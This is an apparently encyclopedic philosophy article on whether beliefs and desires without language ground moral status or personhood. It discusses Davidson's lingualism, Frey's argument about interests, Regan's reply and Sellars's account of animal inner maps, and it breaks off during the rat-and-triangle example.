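# Beliefs and desires without language as a criterion of personhood and moral status

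## What the criterion says and the terms it uses

People explain one another's behavior by citing beliefs and desires. For example, they might say that a woman took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. They explain the behavior of animals, and lately of some AI systems, in the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are literally true of a being that has no language, and about what would follow morally if they were. On one view, which can be called the attitude criterion, having beliefs and desires is enough for moral status, or even for personhood, whether or not the being can put them into words.

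Suppose a dog sees its owner carry a ball into a hallway with two doors and come back without it. The dog looks behind the left-hand door, finds nothing, and goes straight to the right-hand one. It seems to have reasoned that the ball is behind one door or the other and is not behind the left, so it is behind the right. The philosopher Aberdein recounts that John Preston of Queens' College used a similar example at Cambridge in 1615, when he argued in a dispute before King James that dogs use logic. In Preston's version, a hound tracking a hare smells that the hare did not go one way and runs off the other "with open mouth". The pattern of argument goes back to Chrysippus, a Greek logician of the third century BC.

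### Attitudes, content and inference

If the dog reasons like this, it has propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content a "that" clause can give. In "the dog believes that the ball is behind the right-hand door", the words after "that" give the content, and believing is the attitude. The dog could also have a different attitude to the same content, such as wanting the ball to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* describes believing something as roughly taking it to be the case, which doesn't require thinking about it at the time. If the ball is somewhere else, the dog's belief is false, but its desire for the ball to be there is unsatisfied rather than false.

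Two thoughts can differ in content even when they are about the same thing. Rowlands (2016), in *Are animals persons?*, borrows a case in which a man looks at a shop window and sees the reflection of someone whose pants are on fire. He thinks, "That man's pants are on fire." Then he realizes that the reflection is his own and thinks, "My pants are on fire." Both thoughts are about the same pair of pants, but only the second will make him run for water.

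Many inner states guide behavior without being beliefs. For example, seeing an empty space behind a door might put the dog into a state whose only effect is to send it to the nearest door it has not checked. That state would be only a trigger, but it would get the dog to the ball as fast as a deduction would.

Beliefs can be used in a wider range of inferences than subdoxastic states, which also store information but are not beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, illustrates this with the rules of grammar. Native speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, though they usually cannot say how, and Stich supposes that some state inside them stores the rules. Suppose a linguist believes one of these rules and also believes that if the rule holds, Chomsky is badly mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is badly mistaken. An ordinary speaker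 who stores the same rule and has the same belief about what follows from it will not draw that conclusion, because the stored rule contributes to judgments about sentences and not much else. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other.

An inference-supporting representation is an inner state that stands for how things are and tends to produce further states that its content supports. If a dog has such a representation of a ball as being behind the right-hand door, the effects should go beyond trotting to that door. The dog might go round through the garden if it finds the door shut, or stay where it is if it would rather have its supper.

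This is partly a matter of degree. Stich allows that the isolated states may enter into narrow inferences, and does not specify exactly how widely a state must connect with others to count as a belief. A second mark of beliefs, according to Stich, is that normal adults can become aware of them and report them. Dogs cannot report anything, so anyone who credits them with beliefs has to base the case on how their states connect in inference, or find some sign of awareness other than speech.

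Experiments can sometimes distinguish inference from habit. Watson, Gergely and colleagues (2001), in *Distinguishing logic from association in the solution of an invisible displacement task*, tested 19 dogs and 24 children aged four to six. Each subject saw that a desirable object had disappeared from a container after the container passed behind three screens, and then searched for the object. A searcher who reasons by elimination should speed up after finding nothing behind two screens, because the object must be behind the third. A searcher with only a habit of looking behind screens should slow down, because each failure weakens the habit. The children tended to speed up, while the dogs slowed down.

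However, Huber (2026), in *Popperian Dogs*, reports that three of six dogs solved a different task that called for elimination. Success is also hard to interpret. In a common test, an experimenter shows an animal that one of two cups is empty, and the animal picks the other. *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* raises the possibility that the animal just avoids the empty cup, without representing the two cups as possible locations of the food.

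*Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition* (2009) draws on robotics to suggest an explanation other than deduction or reflex. The dog may have an inner map of its surroundings and reason about probabilities on it, so that finding one spot empty makes the remaining spots more likely. Such a dog would have no "or" or "not" in its head, but it could still have inference-supporting representations, because its states would stand for where things are and would lead to other states that they support.

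### Moral status and persons

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might make them cruel to human beings. If that were the only reason to be gentle with a dog, the dog would have no moral status, because the reason concerns only the good of other people.

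Philosophers call a being with moral status a moral patient. A moral agent is a being that is responsible for what it does, so praising or blaming it makes sense. Most human adults are both. A baby is a patient but not an agent, because others have duties to it but it has none. Francescotti (2007) applies this distinction to animals in *Animal Mind and Animal Ethics*, arguing that if Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer are right that the capacity to suffer is enough to make an individual an object of moral concern, an animal can be one without being responsible for its actions.

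For utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good and harm they do, a being has moral status if its interests count in that total. Other philosophers hold that a being with moral status can itself be wronged, even by an act that does more good than harm overall. Some of them add that status comes in degrees, the highest being full moral status. Full status gives a being very strong protection against being killed, experimented on or made to suffer, even when harming it would benefit several others. Some philosophers also include a strong reason to help such beings and treat them fairly. All who have full status have it equally. A rabbit might have some status but not full status, in which case there would be a reason not to kill it in a medical experiment, but a much weaker one than for a human being.

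A person, in the moral sense, is a being with the fullest moral status. Rowlands distinguishes this sense from two others, the legal and the metaphysical. A legal person is whatever the law recognizes as one. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions corporations and sovereign states among the entities on which people confer personhood, and Rowlands notes that campaigners for great apes have had some success in some jurisdictions. Legal personhood depends heavily on social and legal history, and it is poor evidence about an entity's mind. In the metaphysical sense, a person is a being with certain features, such as reason or self-awareness, regardless of its legal or moral status.

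Discussion of those features usually starts with John Locke. In "Of Identity and Diversity", a chapter he added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and that can think of itself as the same thinker at different times and places. The definition doesn't mention the human body. Locke discussed a story about a parrot in Brazil that answered questions sensibly. He thought people who heard such a bird philosophize would call it a very intelligent parrot, not a man, while a creature of human shape with no more reason than a parrot would still be a man, though a dull one. So "man" and "person" mean different things, and a being could be either without being the other.

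Later in the chapter Locke called "person" a "forensic term, appropriating actions and their merit". "Forensic" here means relating to courts of law. On this account, to call someone a person is to treat past actions as theirs to answer for, with reward or punishment to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains how this use fits his definition: beings that can think of themselves as lasting over time can plan ahead with punishment and reward in view. Locke also confined the word to agents "capable of a law, and happiness, and misery", so a person must have feelings as well as an understanding of rules.

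In *Conditions of Personhood*, the philosopher Dennett finds two intertwined notions of a person. The metaphysical notion is roughly that of an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent, and the moral notion is that of an accountable agent with both rights and responsibilities. Dennett illustrates the difference with a man who has been declared insane. Others stop holding him accountable and deny him most rights, but they still interact with him almost as they would with anyone else.

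Dennett's moral notion of a person is narrower than full moral status, though. Most people think babies have full moral status, even though babies aren't accountable for anything. It seems best to use "person" to mean a being with the fullest moral status, and to treat accountability, like reason and self-awareness, as one proposed condition for that status.

### The argument and its versions

The argument for extending moral status or personhood to beings without language then has three premises and a conclusion:

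1. Inference-supporting representations that guide action are enough for having beliefs and desires.
2. Some beings without language have such representations.
3. Having beliefs and desires is enough for having moral status (or, in a stronger version, for being a person).
4. So some beings without language have moral status (or are persons).

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. The premises need different kinds of support because step 1 is a claim about what beliefs and desires are, step 2 is largely a matter for experiment, and step 3, the attitude criterion itself, is an ethical claim. The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, since a single crow could make it true.

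The argument works only if "belief" means the same thing in step 1 as in step 3. A weaker definition of belief makes it easier to find beliefs in rats and machines, but harder to see why having them should matter morally. Dennett, for example, defines an intentional system as anything whose behavior one can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he counts even a potted ivy that "seeks" the light as a very low-grade one. Step 1 requires more than that, because the system must have inner states that lead from one to another, but this may not be enough to support step 3.

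The status version and the personhood version can imply different protections for the same animal. Suppose a rabbit believes there is a fox by the hedge and wants to reach its burrow. On the status version, the rabbit matters for its own sake, and people need a reason to harm it. On the personhood version, it has the same protection as a human being, so killing it in a medical experiment would be as hard to justify as killing a human being in one. Many people who accept that the rabbit matters would reject that conclusion.

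It is one thing to hold that beliefs and desires are sufficient for moral status and another to hold that they are necessary. Imagine a simple animal that feels pain but has no beliefs or desires, not even a desire for the pain to stop. If beliefs and desires are sufficient but not necessary, this animal may still have moral status because of its pain. If they are necessary, it has none. (Perhaps no such animal could exist. Francescotti asks whether suffering always involves a frustrated desire, and cites Peter Carruthers's view that the frustration is what matters morally about suffering, not the feeling.)

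Beliefs and desires might also be necessary for personhood but not sufficient, which is Dennett's view. He argues that nothing could be a person unless we could successfully ascribe beliefs and desires to it. But we can do the same with a chess-playing computer, which is not a person.

Opponents object to different steps of the argument. Lingualists hold, as *Animal Minds* describes their view, that animals lack beliefs, desires and intentions; Donald Davidson, for example, argued that having thoughts requires language. Lingualists who grant that animals have inner representations reject step 1. Followers of the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars tend to qualify step 1 because they think that concepts belong to beings who can give and ask for reasons, though Nelson (2024), working in this tradition, argues in *The Nonlinguistic Mind* that some animals meet this condition. Defenders of higher-order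 conditions, including Dennett, reject the personhood version of step 3 because they think a person must also have attitudes about attitudes, such as a belief about what somebody else wants.

Sentientists tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Those who think that nothing without sentience can have moral status reject step 3 in both versions. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that many philosophers hold that some kind of consciousness is sufficient for moral status. Someone who holds this without also thinking that consciousness is necessary can accept step 3, since feeling and believing might each be enough.

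## The view that thought requires language, and that animals therefore lack interests

Lingualism is the view that only a being with a public language can have beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes. A public language is one that people speak to each other, like English, rather than a code inside the head. If lingualism is true, the dog in the hallway has no beliefs about the ball, however well it searches, and step 1 of the argument fails. *Animal Minds* explains that lingualists think the concept of a belief rules out beliefs without language, so they can accept that a dog is very clever and still deny that it has beliefs.

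The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known arguments for this view, beginning with "Thought and Talk" (1975). Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, admits that many readers were not persuaded, and reprints a second attempt, "Rational Animals" (1982). There he argues that a belief has its content only among many other beliefs, and that reports of belief distinguish between ways of thinking of the same thing. He also argues that a believer must have the concept of belief and that this concept comes only from communication, though he doesn't claim to have proved any of these points.

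### Malcolm's dog

Davidson takes his main example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbor's cat, which runs toward an oak tree but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would almost certainly be right.

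Davidson asks what would make this a belief about a tree. People who have beliefs about trees also believe that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No single one of these beliefs is essential, but if the dog has none of them, it is hard to see why its state concerns a tree and not a tall thing that cats climb. Wanting the cat to come down, or fearing that it won't, also depends on many other beliefs. So on Davidson's view, a creature that has any attitudes must have many.

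Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, illustrates the point with a dog, Fido, who sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and later digs in the right spot. But Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear, and nobody could explain to him how a real bone differs from a plastic one coated in flavored soy. If a human were that ignorant about bones and could never learn better, we would hesitate to say that he believed anything about them.

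This seems to show that Fido lacks our concept of a bone, but not that he lacks every concept of the thing in the ground. He may expect it to smell a certain way, to be good to chew, to stay where it is, and to disappear if another dog finds it first. These expectations form a small network of beliefs, which would give his belief a correspondingly crude content. Hans-Johann Glock, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Minds*, defends a similar position, that animals can have simple thoughts of the kind that can be expressed in nonverbal behavior. Davidson concedes that his point about networks suggests only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

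Davidson also thinks that a dog's behavior cannot settle which of several beliefs it has. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight. A person who doesn't know this could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. Belief reports are therefore intensional, which means that a true report can become false when we replace one description of a thing with another description of the same thing. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or that it went up the tree it climbed last time. He doubts that we are ascribing a belief at all if these questions have no answers.

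One might try to avoid the problem by saying only that the dog thinks, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson replies that the dog must still pick out the tree in some way, and we need to know how.

But behavior can distinguish some ways of thinking of a thing, even without words. The man who sees his own reflection runs for water only when he realizes that the burning pants are his. A dog might growl at its owner in a mask, then wag its tail when it catches the owner's scent. It would be natural to say that the dog recognized its owner by smell and not by sight, and so thought of the same man in two ways. Nothing the dog does depends on a tree's age, however, so it seems sensible to say that it doesn't think of any tree as the oldest in sight.

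Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), also finds a gap in the logic. Even if attitudes and sentences both have definite contents and show intensionality, this shows that attitudes require language only if nothing except language has these features, and Davidson gives no argument for that. Roskies also doubts that all human beliefs have definite contents. And even if thought did need something like sentences, they might be sentences in an inner code, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor calls a language of thought, and a dog could have those without understanding any spoken language.

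### Contents that nobody can state

A simpler response to both arguments is that we may just not know what the dog believes. Stich discusses David Armstrong's version. Armstrong thinks that when we say "the dog believes that his master is at the door", we use our own concepts to refer to a belief made of canine ones. The dog has some concept that picks out the man we call its master, another that picks out the door, and a third that covers roughly the cases where one thing is at another. Armstrong allows that it may take animal psychologists generations to find out exactly what these concepts are.

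A person can believe something that other people lack the words for. Gauker (2025), making a different point in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, mentions the German word "Gewohnheit", which can mean either a habit or a custom. An English speaker may struggle to translate a German's remark that praying before meals is a family's "Gewohnheit", but nobody would conclude that the German has no belief about the family. A lingualist can reply that the German has a sentence that fixes the content of the belief, while the dog has no such sentence. This difference is real, but it helps the lingualist only if nothing except a sentence could fix a belief's content, which is what lingualists are trying to establish.

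Stich rejects Armstrong's proposal for another reason. He thinks we have difficulty saying what animals believe because of how people assign contents to beliefs, not because we know too little about animals, so generations of research would not remove the difficulty. But he does not conclude that animals lack beliefs. He thinks people who agree on all the facts about a dog could still disagree about whether "belief" applies to it, and that the question is moot. If so, Davidson's first two arguments leave lingualism and its rivals about equally well supported.

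The main evidence that animals have beliefs is that ascribing beliefs to them works. We can often predict what a dog will do by asking what it wants and where it thinks that thing is, and we usually have no other practical way to predict it. Davidson accepts this but thinks it doesn't prove that dogs have beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an airplane and believes that turning left will help. This observer might have good grounds for the explanation and still be wrong, since the missile moves as it does because of what its designers wanted and believed.

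The comparison between a dog and a missile is not very close. Nobody designed the dog, so we can't trace its apparent beliefs to someone else's, and Davidson grants that animals behave in a much wider range of ways than missiles do. Stich's case for animal beliefs also includes the point that, given our common ancestry with dogs and the similarities in behavior, it would be odd if beliefs and desires explained what people do but not what dogs do. Davidson therefore needs to name something that thought requires and only language can supply.

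### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson argues that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Suppose I believe that there is a coin in my pocket, and I empty the pocket and find nothing. I am surprised. Davidson distinguishes this from being startled, since a loud noise could startle a creature with no beliefs. To be surprised, I have to notice a contrast between what I believed earlier and what I believe now. I come to think that my earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief, and I couldn't have it without the concept of belief. Davidson claims that no creature could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises like this, so every believer must have the concept.

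Davidson's claim is about what a believer must be able to do. It does not imply that all thinking is self-conscious, or that people form a second belief about every belief they have. He illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and has no language. One day he heats a piece of metal and finds that it won't bend under his hammer. He paces about, sits staring for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss takes this as strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson thinks Weiss's description assumes too much, but agrees that if Arthur really is surprised, he has reflective thoughts.

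Roskies replies that "the concept of belief" could mean several things, and that Davidson's argument fails on each of them. On a demanding reading, having the concept means understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Psychologists test this by having a child watch someone put a toy away and leave the room. Another person then moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Most developmental psychologists hold that children begin to pass at about four. But a child of two or three can say "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that this child has beliefs. Some researchers think that even infants understand false beliefs when the test does not rely on words. If they are right, the concept doesn't depend on language, and if they are wrong, young children have beliefs without having the concept, so Davidson's argument loses a premise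 either way.

On a much weaker reading, having the concept of belief only requires understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks that surprise can show this understanding, and that infants are capable of surprise. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, infants as young as five months watched an experimenter put one toy behind a screen and then a second. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations.

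Davidson could object that these infants are startled rather than surprised. A long look suggests that something has not matched the infant's expectation, but it doesn't show that the infant thinks, "I was wrong about the toys." This objection seems fair, but if surprise requires a thought about one's own earlier belief, it is harder to defend Davidson's premise that every believer must be capable of surprise. When I find my pocket empty, I could stop believing that the coin is there and start looking for it on the floor, without thinking about my earlier belief. Davidson himself says that being surprised is a further step beyond changing one's mind, but he gives no reason why a creature that can change its mind must also be capable of surprise.

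Roskies also considers an intermediate reading, on which a believer must be able to ascribe mental states to others. Some apes seem to keep track of what a rival can and cannot see, which would meet this requirement if ascribing any mental state counts. The evidence that animals ascribe beliefs is much weaker, as Roskies acknowledges, and ascribing beliefs may require language. But then Davidson would have to explain why a dog must have beliefs about what other dogs believe before it can believe that a cat is up a tree. Roskies suspects that the argument persuades people because they take "concept of belief" in a weak sense when Davidson says that believers need it, and in a strong sense when he says that it requires language.

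### Triangulation

Davidson's last claim is that a creature can get the concept of belief only by communicating. Having that concept means understanding that a belief can be true or false whatever the believer thinks, and so having the idea of an objective world. Conversation is certainly enough to give someone the concept. If two people disagree about whether a bird is a cormorant, each must take the other to be talking about the same bird and understand that one of them is mistaken.

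Davidson uses an analogy with surveying to suggest that nothing else would be enough. A surveyor can work out how far away a tower is by sighting it from both ends of a line whose length is known. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig 2011) explains that the line's length and the two angles fix the triangle. Someone who could not move from one spot would know the tower's direction but not its distance. Davidson thinks a creature on its own is similarly limited. It can react to things successfully, but nothing gives it the idea of how they are independently of its reactions. For that it needs a second creature that responds to the same things, with language connecting the two as the line connects the surveyor's two positions.

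This is the weakest part of the argument, and Davidson knows it. He claims that communication is the only route to the idea of objective truth and can't think of another, but he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this". Roskies points out that the triangle doesn't require words. Two creatures could hunt the same animal and respond to one another's movements, and they would have two viewpoints on a shared object. It is also unclear how the process could begin. To use you as a second viewpoint on the world, I must already take you to be part of the world and not part of how things seem to me, so I must already have the distinction that you were supposed to give me. An earlier dissertation, *Enzo and Me* (Roskies 2004), concludes that Davidson's story has to presuppose what it is meant to explain.

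Some lingualists accept that Davidson's argument fails but try to defend his conclusion in another way. *Animal Belief* (2000), for example, argues that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. If I think the milk is in the fridge and then find that it isn't, either someone has moved it or I was wrong all along. Telling these apart requires thinking about what would have been the case, and the article holds that such thinking requires language. A critic could question that last claim, or ask why a dog that never considers the difference couldn't still believe that its bowl is empty.

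### Frey's argument about interests

None of this yet says anything about how to treat animals. In a footnote to "Rational Animals", Davidson writes that he sees no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts or language than to those with them. *Animal Belief* likewise holds that denying beliefs to animals has no moral implications. R. G. Frey disagreed. He was a preference utilitarian, meaning that he judged acts by how far they satisfy preferences, and in *Interests and Rights* (1980) he used a form of lingualism to argue that animals have no interests for morality to consider. The argument runs roughly as follows:

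1. A being has interests, in the sense that matters morally, only if it has desires.
2. To desire something, a being must believe that it lacks it.
3. To believe something is to hold a sentence true.
4. Animals have no sentences to hold true.
5. So animals have no beliefs, no desires and no interests.

For example, a woman who wants a bicycle believes that she doesn't have one, and on Frey's account this means that she takes the sentence "I don't have a bicycle" to be true. Likewise, to say that a cat believes the door is locked is to say that it takes the sentence "The door is locked" to be true. Frey saw no reason to think that a cat does this. He said the same of human infants, so if the argument works, a baby has no interests in this sense either.

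In a passage reproduced in Animal Ethics' *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), Frey says that animals suffer and so must be conscious, but that they lack the reflective awareness that lets people see their experiences as their own. He rejects the reading, sometimes made by his critics, that he denies animals suffer.

This concession is hard to reconcile with Frey's denial that animals have desires. An animal in pain usually struggles to get away from whatever is hurting it, which looks like wanting the pain to stop. If suffering always involves a desire of that kind, then an animal that suffers has at least one desire. Frey could answer that pain makes the animal struggle without the animal wanting anything. But then he must either accept that its suffering doesn't count morally or explain why it counts without appealing to desires.

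### Regan's reply

Frey's best-known opponent was Tom Regan, who argued that animals have rights. In the preface to a later edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) writes that some animals "believe and desire, remember and anticipate, plan and intend". He is most confident of this for mentally normal mammals aged one year or more, and counts them among what he calls subjects-of-a-life. He also complains that Frey credits animals with nearly as little mental life as Descartes did.

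The reply to Frey starts from how children learn to talk. Suppose a father holds up a ball and says "ball" to a child who doesn't know any words yet.

1. To learn the word, the child has to connect it with the ball, and not with the father's hand or the act of lifting.
2. This means that the child takes the sound to go with that object, which is already a belief.
3. If believing were holding a sentence true, a child without sentences could not have this belief, and so could never learn a first word.
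4. Children do learn their first words. So some beliefs come before sentences, and believing is not the same as holding a sentence true.

If this is right, a lack of sentences doesn't show that a baby has no beliefs, or that a cat has none. The reply doesn't prove that cats have beliefs, though, and a lingualist can dispute its second step. Davidson, for instance, thinks that early word learning only involves forming associations, which adults encourage by rewarding the right sounds. On this view the child has no beliefs at first and acquires them along with language. Davidson admits that we have no good vocabulary for describing the stages in between. Someone who finds it obvious that a one-year-old can believe that her ball is under the sofa will consider this account of children a serious drawback of lingualism.

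There are other reasons to doubt that belief is an attitude to a sentence. An English speaker and a German speaker can both believe that the door is locked, although they have no sentence in common. Roskies notes that philosophers disagree about what the objects of belief are. Some think they are sentences, others think they are states of affairs, and others think they are sets of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be in which the belief would be true. On either of the last two accounts, a cat could believe that the door is locked by being suitably related to the door's being locked, without any sentence being involved.

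In that case the third premise of Frey's argument is false. The fourth may still be true, but it no longer has any bearing on whether cats have beliefs. Frey also argued that a believer needs beliefs about beliefs, and that these require language. This is close to Davidson's argument from surprise, and Roskies's objections apply to it as well. Davidson's position doesn't depend on Frey's third premise, because he holds only that a creature with no language has no thoughts, not that every thought needs a sentence to express it.

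Frey did not think that Regan had refuted him, and said in a comment published by the National Humanities Center (2011) that he had dealt with Regan's criticisms in a number of papers on animal experimentation. At least one of his later papers, *Moral community and animal research in medicine* (Frey, 1997), takes a different approach to the moral question. In it, he argues that how we treat both animals and humans should depend partly on the quality of their lives, which depends on how rich those lives are. He accepts that, to be consistent, researchers should experiment on a human being with a low quality of life before an animal with a higher one. This conclusion assumes that an animal's life can go well or badly enough to matter morally.

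In his original argument, Frey agrees with defenders of the attitude criterion that beliefs and desires matter morally, but disagrees about who has them. Carruthers, in *Sympathy and subjectivity*, also gives frustrated desire more moral weight than feeling, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Frey, since he thinks that animals could deserve sympathy even if their mental states had no felt quality. By Frey's values, if a crow that pulls at the lid of a box wants the food inside, it has an interest in getting the food. That would be enough for the crow to count morally, but not for it to be a person.

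## Sellars on how animals represent and infer without language

Wilfrid Sellars sounds like a lingualist in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), where he wrote that all awareness of sorts, resemblances, facts and even particular things "is a linguistic affair". But in "Mental Events" (1981), he called the idea of awareness before language "perfectly intelligible" and described animals as making inner maps, perceiving, inferring and wanting. His readers disagree about how much he was granting animals. If he was granting them beliefs and desires, he supports step 1 of the argument, though his earlier work inspired many of its opponents.

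### Awareness and the Myth of the Given

Sellars's 1956 claim is called psychological nominalism. Nominalism is the view that the world contains only particular things. Suppose there are three wooden triangles, one equilateral, one isosceles and one right-angled. Plato would say that they all share in a further thing, the form of triangularity. A nominalist denies that this form exists, and so has to explain what people are aware of when they notice that all three objects are triangular. Nelson explains in *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities* that Sellars thought "triangularity" looks like the name of a thing but really classifies words, such as "triangular" in English and "dreieckig" in German. If so, a creature without a language cannot be aware of triangularity.

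Sellars was also attacking what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that some states can support knowledge, as beliefs do, while needing no concepts, like sensations. On this idea, having a sensation of a red patch could be enough for knowing that one is having it. Sellars replied that knowing this requires classifying the patch as red, which takes a concept, and he thought that concepts come with a public language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* takes him to mean that there is no awareness at all before language. On this strict reading, a dog can respond to a ball but cannot be aware of it as a ball, or as anything else.

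### Meaning as a role

Sellars's later account of animals grew out of his theory of meaning. He thought that to say "et" in French means *and* is to say that "et" does the same job in French as "and" does in English. There is no object called "and" for the French word to stand for. He gave the same account of words that do seem to stand for something, so that "rot" in German means *red* because it does the job that "red" does in English.

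A word's job, or functional role, consists of three kinds of moves. In an entry move, something in the world prompts a person to speak, as when someone sees a dog and says "A dog!" Moves within the language lead from one statement to another, such as from "That's a dog" to "That's an animal". In an exit move, words lead to action, as when someone hears that the dog is friendly and pets it. Sellars liked to compare words to chess pieces, since a piece is a bishop because of how it moves, not what it is made of.

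Sellars invented a kind of quotation mark to talk about these roles. A word between dots, such as •red•, is a common noun for anything that does the job of the English word, so German "rot"s are •red•s. How close the match must be depends on the purpose. *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (Akagi 2009) gives Sellars's example of a Germany where "oder" always means "one or the other or both" and an England where "or" always means "one or the other but not both". We could still count "oder" as an •or• for some purposes but not for others. The same flexibility matters for animals, whose states only partly match our sentences.

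Sellars treated thoughts in the same way. He held that we understand thinking on the model of speech, as something inside a person that plays the role of a spoken sentence. It doesn't have to consist of words, and Sellars was willing to suppose that it consists of events in the brain. So we can ask whether something in a rat's brain plays part of the role of an English sentence.

However, people can use words correctly or incorrectly, which suggests that roles depend on rules, and rats do not follow rules. Sellars had already met this difficulty in explaining how children learn to talk. To obey a rule, one must understand it, and if understanding a rule requires language, nobody could learn a first language by obeying its rules.

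Sellars separated rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. "If you have made a promise, keep it" is a rule of the first kind, which an agent can obey. "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour" is a standard that a clock can meet or miss but cannot obey. Behavior can meet such a standard by being pattern-governed, meaning that it fits a pattern because something selected it for fitting, not because anyone intended it to. Parents encourage a child who says "red" when looking at red things and discourage the child from saying "blue", so the child's speech comes to fit the pattern long before the child can state it. Natural selection similarly shaped the dances by which bees direct one another to food. A falling piece of chalk also behaves regularly, but it cannot fall incorrectly because nothing selected the way it falls.

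### Inner maps

In *Mental events*, Sellars (1981) applied these ideas to animals. He argued that a state of an organism represents something only because it belongs to a system of dispositions by which the organism "constructs maps of itself in its environment" and places its own behavior on them. The idea owes something to the psychologist Edward Tolman. According to Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, Tolman ran rats through mazes and concluded that they steer by a cognitive map of where they are in relation to their goal. Sellars referred to such maps as early as 1949.

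Akagi finds two requirements in "Mental Events" for a state to be part of such a map. Its structure must resemble that of the place it maps, and it must work with the animal's other states and its movements as a strategy for finding that place. A rat might have one state for its nest and another for a food store, related in a way that matches the route between the two places. These states would form a map only if the rat could use the match to get from one place to the other.

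Sellars called the structural match picturing. He took the word from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had compared the relation between language and the world to the relation between a gramophone record's groove and the music. The groove's waves vary with the sound, though the groove looks nothing like music. Sellars introduced picturing in "Being and Being Known" (1960) by imagining a robot that explores its surroundings. He added there that a groove pictures music only because of how people make and play records. deVries (2012), in *Sellars, Realism and Kantian Thinking*, similarly warns against treating representation in Sellars as a simple geometric projection, like a perspective drawing.

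A picture needs a use as well as a match with what it pictures. Koons and Sachs point out that the items on two causally unconnected lists can be paired in indefinitely many ways. With enough ingenuity, one could even match a college football team's wins and losses with the growth of a tree in Cleveland, to take Akagi's example, but the team's record would not be a picture of the tree. The animal's own activity settles which match counts. If a rat's inner state changes when the rat passes a certain corner, and the changed state sends the rat left toward the food, then the state is tied to that corner rather than another.

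Sellars called road maps "parasitical" because they are maps only if someone could use them to get around. A rat's map does not depend on people in this way, because an animal perceives, infers, remembers, wants and acts. Sellars held that these capacities are essentially connected, so on his view nothing in a rat could represent the way to the food if the rat never wanted anything.

Koons and Sachs stress that these maps cover time as well as space. Someone who lights a match has to represent the striking as coming before the flame. They also explain how a map can be wrong. Isabella, a driver in Urbana, Illinois, thinks Chicago lies to the south. She drives south expecting to reach Chicago, and when she doesn't, she has a reason to change her map. She can't step outside her own way of representing things to compare the map with the world, but she doesn't need to, because she can notice that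 her expectation failed. A rat that goes left for food and finds none is in much the same position.

### A language without predicates

Sellars imagined a language called Jumblese to answer the worry that a map seems too different from a sentence to have the content of a belief. The sentence "The tomato is red" has a subject, which picks something out, and a predicate, which describes it, whereas a rat's state presumably has no such parts. Jumblese has names but no predicates. Its writers say that a tomato is red by putting the tomato's name in bold, and that a table is brown by putting the table's name in italics. To say that the red tomato is on the brown table, they put the bold name above the italic one.

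Ordinary maps work in a similar way. The circle for Urbana refers to the town, while the circle's size shows the town's population and its position shows the town's distance from Chicago. Sellars concluded that animals' states can refer to things and characterize them without containing anything like a subject or a predicate. If he was right, Frey's argument about cats and locked doors wrongly assumed that an animal must have sentences to represent a particular thing as being a certain way.

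But predicates do have advantages. O'Shea, in *Historical Reflections on Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) on Thought and Representation*, quotes Sellars as saying that they allow a sophistication that would otherwise be impossible, for instance in the use of "not", "all" and "some". A map can easily show a lake in the eastern valley, but it can't easily show that there is a lake in one of two valleys without showing which. A dog that thinks "the ball is behind one door or the other" would need more than a simple map. It could use a map that represents how likely each door is, as in the explanation of Chrysippus' dog that draws on robotics.

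### The rat and the triangle

Sellars tested his account on the case of a rat that has learned to leap at panels with triangles painted on them. The triangles vary in shape, so the rat isn't just responding to one familiar figure. Seeing a triangle produces an inner state in the rat, φ, which resembles the English sentence "This is triangular" in that triangles prompt both. One might conclude that the rat represents the panel as a triangle.

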